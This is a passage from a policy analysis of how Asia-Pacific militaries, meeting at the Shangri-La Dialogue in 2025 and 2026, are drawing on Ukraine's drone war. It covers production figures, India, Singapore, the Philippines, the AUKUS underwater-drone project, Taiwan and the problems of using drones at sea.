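| Reporter's lower figure, 2026 | Estimated output | 3.65 million | 30 days |
| Senior Ukrainian official, 2026 | Rate he called inadequate | 4 million | 27 days |
| Stringer, 2026 | Forecast output | 5 million | 22 days |
| Reporter's higher figure, 2026 | Estimated output | 7.3 million | 15 days |
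| Kozenko, 2025 | Claimed capacity | 10 million | 11 days |

The gap is large on any of these figures, but it does not measure military strength. The American number is a total for a future date, while the Ukrainian ones are yearly rates. More importantly, they may count different things. Kozenko included drones for air, land and sea, so an FPV drone that flies 20 kilometres counts the same as a boat that can shoot down a fighter jet or an aircraft that can reach a refinery deep inside Russia. Small drones make up most of any total because they are much cheaper. For the price of one $40,000 Shahed-type drone, a country could buy eight to 40 Ukrainian interceptors and report a much larger number, without gaining any ability to strike distant targets.

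Short-range drones are useful to Ukraine because its soldiers are within a few kilometres of the enemy. American forces in the western Pacific would often be hundreds of kilometres from the enemy across open water, where most of the drones Ukraine makes could not reach a target unless a ship or larger aircraft carried them within range first.

Another problem with simple totals is that drones can become outdated. Ukraine used up more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so 300,000 would have lasted it about six weeks, and new designs could quickly replace those that no longer worked. A peacetime army would have to store its drones, and many could be out of date before a war began. If Hegseth is right about weekly adaptation, it would be more useful to know how many drones American factories could make each month once fighting started, and how quickly they could change the design.

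### Shared standards and joint development

Hegseth had said more about drones on stage at the 2025 meeting. ExecutiveGov quotes him describing a project to develop common standards for small drones across the Indo-Pacific, find secure sources for their critical components and make supplies of those parts more resilient. It was one of the first projects of the Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience, a group of 14 allies and partners, along with one to repair the radars of P-8 patrol aircraft in Australia. His predecessor, Lloyd Austin, had announced a regional defence industry initiative at the 2024 meeting, which appears to have been the same partnership.

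The US-ASEAN Business Council (2025) adds that Hegseth stressed the use of American autonomous systems through a separate public-private initiative, the Maritime Security Consortium. The council represents companies that could profit from such projects, and it presented his speech as good news for the region's defence market.

Common standards could help allies repair one another's drones and share batteries, radios or software. They could also slow the adaptation that Hegseth praised a year later. If a standard specifies only how the parts connect, a manufacturer can replace a jammed radio and keep everything else, but if it specifies the radio itself, several governments must agree to every change. Hegseth's emphasis on secure components probably reflected concern about Chinese parts, which are common in small drones. He did not return to the project in his 2026 speech, although outside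 the conference that day he joined Australia and Britain in announcing joint work on underwater drones, CBS News reported.

In 2026, Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said his country and Ukraine were developing drones and electronic warfare equipment together. He presented such cooperation as a way for small states to take part in defence production. He spoke in the second plenary, shortly after Hegseth, and endorsed Hegseth's call for strong, self-reliant partners. Lithuania was spending 5.38 per cent of GDP on defence, above the 3.5 per cent that Hegseth wanted.

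Kaunas also looked for partners in Singapore, where he met defence companies and invited one, ST Engineering, to test a counter-drone system in Lithuania, according to Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence. The ministry gives no quantities, prices or delivery dates for this work or the projects with Ukraine. But joint development could give Lithuania regular contact with engineers who learn within days when a design has stopped working, which buying finished drones would not.

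DW found that only Spoljaric questioned whether building more weapons would make countries safer at the 2026 meeting. "Where weapons are produced, weapons end up being used," she said, and she asked governments to consider the human and material losses when drawing up defence budgets. Hegseth had argued the opposite that morning, telling delegates that those who long for peace must prepare for war. Cheap drones sharpen this disagreement because they soon become obsolete, whereas a submarine can deter an enemy for decades without firing. An army that wants to keep its factories running and its designs current has to keep replacing its drones.

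## What have Asia-Pacific militaries concluded about attrition and autonomy?

Asia-Pacific governments have mostly added drones to the ships, submarines and aircraft they were already buying. Singapore has drawn most openly on Ukraine's experience, setting up drone units and training its conscripts. India learned more from its own brief war with Pakistan in May 2025 than from Ukraine. Australia is paying for equipment for large underwater drones, which have little in common with the cheap aircraft over Ukraine's front line.

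### India

General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, came to the 2025 Dialogue three weeks after India's ceasefire with Pakistan. The Week's *CDS Anil Chauhan to address Singapore's Shangri La Dialogue on Saturday* (2025) lists two talks, one on future wars and one on defence innovation. He gave the innovation talk on the panel where Kozenko promoted Ukraine's drones.

According to The Free Press Journal's *CDS General Anil Chauhan Stresses Innovation And Self-Reliance* (2025), Chauhan told that panel that four trends would shape warfare: sensors in every domain, long-range precision and hypersonic weapons, crewed systems working with autonomous ones, and AI on the battlefield. His list did not include cheap drones in large numbers, which were Kozenko's subject.

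DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest from India's defence research organisation, includes an *Economic Times* report on Chauhan's other remarks. He said armies should disperse their forces, and India would need separate organisations for drones, electronic warfare and uncrewed aircraft that work with crewed ones. His examples came from the fighting with Pakistan. He praised the Akash, an Indian air defence missile, because it had worked in one network with Indian and foreign radars. In interviews on the sidelines, he also gave the first official admission that India had lost fighter jets, and said it had corrected its tactics and resumed strikes within days.

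Chauhan concluded that India should avoid wars of attrition. He said that long wars slow national development and that keeping an army mobilised for months is a huge expense even without combat. A country that expects to stop fighting within days has little reason to build factories for 200,000 drones a month. But its opponent may refuse to stop, and Russia did not plan for a long war in 2022 either. Chauhan also worried that governments might be more tempted to use force if automation reduced the human toll, which he called "a dangerous trend".

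He spoke about drones in more detail at home later that year. The Free Press Journal's *Self-Reliance In UAVs, Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems A Strategic Imperative For India* quotes him as saying that drones were making large platforms vulnerable. He added that on 10 May Pakistan had used unarmed drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, and that none of them had damaged anything in India. If so, the drones India faced are weak evidence that large platforms are vulnerable, though he had an obvious interest in saying they had failed.

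Indian officers had been studying foreign drone wars before the fighting. *Final Report* (2025), from an April seminar at CENJOWS, an Indian armed forces think tank, recommends a national counter-drone authority and changes to the 2021 drone rules. Chauhan spoke at the seminar. The clearest spending commitment from this period covers all defence research. DRDO's chairman said the defence minister had promised to raise research's share of the defence budget from 5 to 10 per cent within five years.

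### Singapore

Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said in his 2026 Dialogue speech that no government wanted an AI-enabled weapon it could not control (Chan, 2026, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing, at the 6th Plenary Session*). He did not mention drones or name Ukraine, though he referred to conflicts in "Eastern Europe and the Middle East" that had disrupted supply chains. He also described a "Regulation Paradox", in which early rules may stifle innovation but late ones may come after bad habits have set in. Singapore has helped the Netherlands and South Korea convene international talks on military AI.

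Singapore's ministers have been far more specific in parliament. In March 2025 Chan's predecessor, Ng Eng Hen, cited an estimate that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, a hundred times its pre-war output. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025), he announced an air force centre for drone warfare, an army centre to get drones to units faster, and a group to develop defences against drones. Uncrewed boats were already patrolling the Singapore Strait. They can warn a vessel with lights and sirens before an operator fires their 12.7 mm guns.

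Ng announced these changes alongside much larger purchases. Singapore planned to buy two more submarines, for a total of six, and eight more F-35 fighters beyond the 12 already chosen. Defence spending would rise by 12.4 per cent to about S$23.4 billion, although he attributed the increase to projects that the pandemic had delayed.

Chan continued this policy. In February 2026 he said that Ukraine's drones had inflicted "disproportionate damage on a bigger and stronger aggressor", and that countries with few resources could use such technology to complement conventional weapons. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing, at The Committee of Supply*, called this combination a "high-low" mix, which resembles Hegseth's mix of exquisite and attritable systems. For example, the Singapore navy's new combat ships will carry uncrewed craft.

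Singapore's armed forces will teach all service-fit recruits to fly drones and defend against them, and the first reservist units were due to start training with drones in mid-2026, according to Chan's *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing Regarding Extending Drone Operation Training* (2025). At a display in April 2026, one operator controlled a swarm of small reconnaissance drones, and AI turned their pictures into targets for rocket artillery and Apache helicopters, according to the armed forces' magazine Pioneer. Aviation Week's *Singapore Tests Chinook-Launched Drones* (2026) reported in October that the air force had begun trying to launch FPV drones from transport helicopters.

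Singapore's interest in drones predates the war in Ukraine. Chan (2025) told parliament in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing on Adjusting Procurement* that the armed forces have flown them since the late 1980s. Chan himself wrote about drone swarms in 1997, when he was a major. The war probably persuaded Singapore to spread drones beyond specialist units.

### The Philippines

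The Gaze reports that after Gilberto Teodoro met Kozenko in 2025, the Philippine defence department said Manila was keen to learn from Ukraine's defence technology and that Ukraine would soon post a defence attaché there. Ukraine was interested in the Philippines' experience of disaster response at sea. Neither side announced a drone purchase.

The Philippines has also been building its own drones. The air force has unveiled two low-cost models, one with fixed wings and one with rotors, that can switch between reconnaissance and attack. The armed forces are using domestic drones to watch the Batanes islands, the part of the country closest to Taiwan, and investing in 3D-printed components. Engineers are also developing an uncrewed boat, the Sidlak Kanaway, for surveillance and early warning in disputed waters. These details come from Sarah Chan's article *Fiji, Philippines, And Sri Lanka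 Turn To Drones To Boost Maritime Security* (2026) in *Indo-Pacific Defense Forum*, a magazine of the American command in the region. The article gives no production figures.

The Philippine army began developing small drones more than a decade ago and used them against insurgents, so these projects also have local origins. Most of the tasks in the article involve finding ships and watching coasts. Japan, for example, agreed in September 2025 to give Sri Lanka's navy drones worth more than $3 million for surveillance and disaster relief. A patrol drone that returns each day saves money on ships and crews, but a force that expects to lose drones in battle needs a factory to replace them.

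### Australia and the AUKUS project

On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced a joint project for underwater drones after an AUKUS meeting on the sidelines of the Shangri-La Dialogue. The first part of AUKUS, the three countries' 2021 defence pact, will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and the second covers other advanced technology. The drone project is the first "signature project" that all three have agreed under the second part.

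Each of the three countries will keep its own vehicles, and the project will develop payloads that fit all of them, along with supporting systems. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, clarified this the next day, after some early reports said that the countries would build the drones together. Australia will contribute about A$80 million and the others comparable amounts, and Marles expected the first equipment to reach the forces in 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop, Singapore* (2026).

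Marles would not describe the payloads or say whether they were offensive, but his British counterpart, John Healey, mentioned "cutting-edge sensors and weapons systems", as quoted by Hubenko (2026) in *Hegseth says 'no state, including China,' to dominate Asia*. Healey also admitted that AUKUS had until then "talked too much and delivered too little".

One vehicle that could carry the payloads is the Ghost Shark, a long-range underwater drone that Anduril builds in Sydney and the Australian navy already uses. Marles justified the project by Australia's needs as a maritime nation, without presenting it as a lesson from Ukraine or giving a number of vehicles. But interchangeable payloads would let the navies change a drone's sensors or weapons without replacing the vehicle.

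The project also depends more on autonomy than most of Ukraine's drones do. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so without a cable an operator cannot steer a submerged drone by live video as an FPV pilot does. If the new payloads include weapons, the three governments will have to decide whether a drone must surface for permission before it attacks.

### Taiwan and the "hellscape" interview

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones during the 2024 Dialogue. He told *The Washington Post* that he wanted to turn it into an "unmanned hellscape using a number of classified capabilities", as quoted in the South China Morning Post. *US plans 'Hellscape' strategy to defend Taiwan* (Chin, 2024) reports that he spoke to the columnist Josh Rogin on the sidelines. *The Washington Post* published the interview on 10 June,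 eight days after the meeting ended.

Paparo was also on the programme. The official summary of his speech, in Paparo (2024), *Adm. Samuel J. Paparo, Commander of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Opening Remarks*, lists regional security challenges, deterrence and partnerships, but not the drone plan.

According to the Taipei Times (2024), American forces would send thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft against a Chinese invasion fleet as soon as it began to cross the 180-kilometre strait. Paparo said this would make the invaders' lives miserable for a month and buy him time "for the rest of everything". He would use drones to delay an invasion until crewed forces arrived, whereas Ukraine has relied on them for years.

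The plan was also politically sensitive because the United States has traditionally avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, raised this problem a month later. A commander can prepare for a war without promising that the president will enter it, but describing the plan so vividly in public makes the ambiguity harder to maintain. Hegseth was more reserved in 2026. His speech did not mention Taiwan, and when asked about a paused arms sale to the island, he said the decision was President Trump's.

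Taiwan's ministers do not speak at the Dialogue, so foreign officials do most of the public talking there about how to defend the island. Paparo's interview is evidence of American planning but does not show what Taiwan's forces have learned from Ukraine or bought as a result.

### China

Chinese delegates appear to have said little in public at the Dialogue about Ukraine's drones. China's defence minister did not attend in 2026, but Major General Meng did, and he used the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as his example of AI in war. In 2025, Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, from the same university as Meng, sat on a panel about maritime cooperation, according to IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025).

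Morris reports that China reacted to Paparo's interview through the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Meanwhile, according to the *Taipei Times*, Chinese forces regularly sent drones to harass Taiwanese bases on outlying islands. These flights put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war, so they are poor evidence of how China would use drones in an invasion.

### Ukraine's lessons and Iran's

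By mid-2026 ministers in the region could also point to the war with Iran, whose lessons differ from Ukraine's. Chan gave his sharpest warning about drones on 23 June, three weeks after the Dialogue, at a conference in Singapore on that war. In *Opening Remarks by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026), he said that "supposedly weaker actors" had shown they could hold up stronger ones with cheap weapons such as armed drones, and that others might be tempted into "greater adventurism" if major powers could no longer deter them. He had Ukraine and Gaza in mind too.

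In February, Chan used Ukraine to show how drones could help a small country under attack, but by June he was describing a danger to small and large countries alike. Both views make sense for Singapore, which depends on sea routes through its neighbours' waters. Ukraine pushed back a fleet and reopened its ports. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and South-east Asia bore the brunt of the disruption, according to the Middle East Institute's *MEI Annual Conference 2026* (2026). Chan listed armed drones and the "weaponisation of geography" separately, so his speech does not show how far drones were responsible for the closure.

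In 2025, Ng took Singapore's figures on the cost of air defence from another conflict, in which the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones near the entrance to the Red Sea. He said that a hundred drones would cost the attacker about $15 million and that stopping them would cost nearly $250 million, about 17 times as much. Chan reached the same conclusion a year later, saying that Singapore could not use a missile against every drone.

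### Would Ukraine's methods work in Asian seas?

Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea is most relevant to a country that needs to stop a stronger navy but does not need to control the sea. An army invading Taiwan would have to cross open water and then unload its ships close to shore, where they would be slow and crowded. Even if drones failed to hit the largest warships, they could seriously damage the transports. The same applies to a landing on a Philippine island.

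Ukraine receives weapons across its land borders, but Taiwan is an island and would need most of its drones before a war began. Sinking an invasion fleet would not automatically reopen Taiwan's ports, because submarines and missiles could still threaten cargo ships.

Distance rules out many of Ukraine's most common weapons. A fibre-optic FPV drone usually reaches 15 to 25 kilometres, at most about a seventh of the way across the strait. Singapore's tests suggest that Chinooks could carry such drones closer, but a Chinook within 25 kilometres of an enemy fleet is a large and expensive target. Shahed-type drones have more than enough range, but the basic model could hit only fixed targets such as ports. A camera, a long-range data link or software that recognises ships would make it more useful but also more expensive.

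A small drone carries too little explosive to sink a large ship. Even a heavy multirotor could do little more than damage a radar or a crowded deck. To sink warships, Asian navies would probably need explosive boats like Ukraine's, or underwater drones. They could not count on the surprise that helped Ukraine, because China's navy has had several years to prepare.

Bad weather would ground many small aerial drones and make explosive boats harder to steer, but it would also hinder an invader, because landing craft need fairly calm water. The defender's main problem is days when ships can sail but small drones cannot fly reliably. Underwater drones could cover some of those days.

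Jamming may be harder to avoid at sea than on land. Drones' optical fibres are currently too short to cross the strait, so a distant operator depends on satellites or relay aircraft, which an enemy can attack. Navies therefore have a strong reason to let software find and follow ships. A warship on open water is easier to pick out than a soldier in a wood. But merchant ships and fishing boats would also be there, and if a drone lost contact, its operator could not check which ship it had targeted.

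Drones may save soldiers' lives without greatly reducing the number of soldiers an army needs. Chan told parliament that "unmanned" was a misleading word because such systems still need people, though of different kinds. The size of Ukraine's FPV crews supports his point. One operator controlled Singapore's swarm in a peacetime display, which suggests that software could shrink the crews, but those drones were not under fire.

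Dependence on Chinese parts may be the hardest problem to solve. In August 2026 Ukraine was reported to have obtained a European Union exemption to buy drone components from China (CNA, *Europe's race to arm Ukraine*, 2026). Ukraine can buy them because it is not at war with China. A country fighting China would probably lose its supply on the first day, just when it needed to increase production. Singapore's plan to use cheap commercial systems carries some of this risk, although Chan also tells his forces to keep stockpiles and find alternative suppliers.

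Printing parts, as the Philippines is doing, works for frames and brackets but not for chips or batteries. Stockpiling is more practical, but at Ukraine's 2025 rate of use, a three-month reserve would require parts for 600,000 drones. Governments could keep the reserve current by storing motors and airframes, which change slowly, and adding radios and software once they knew what kind of jamming they faced.
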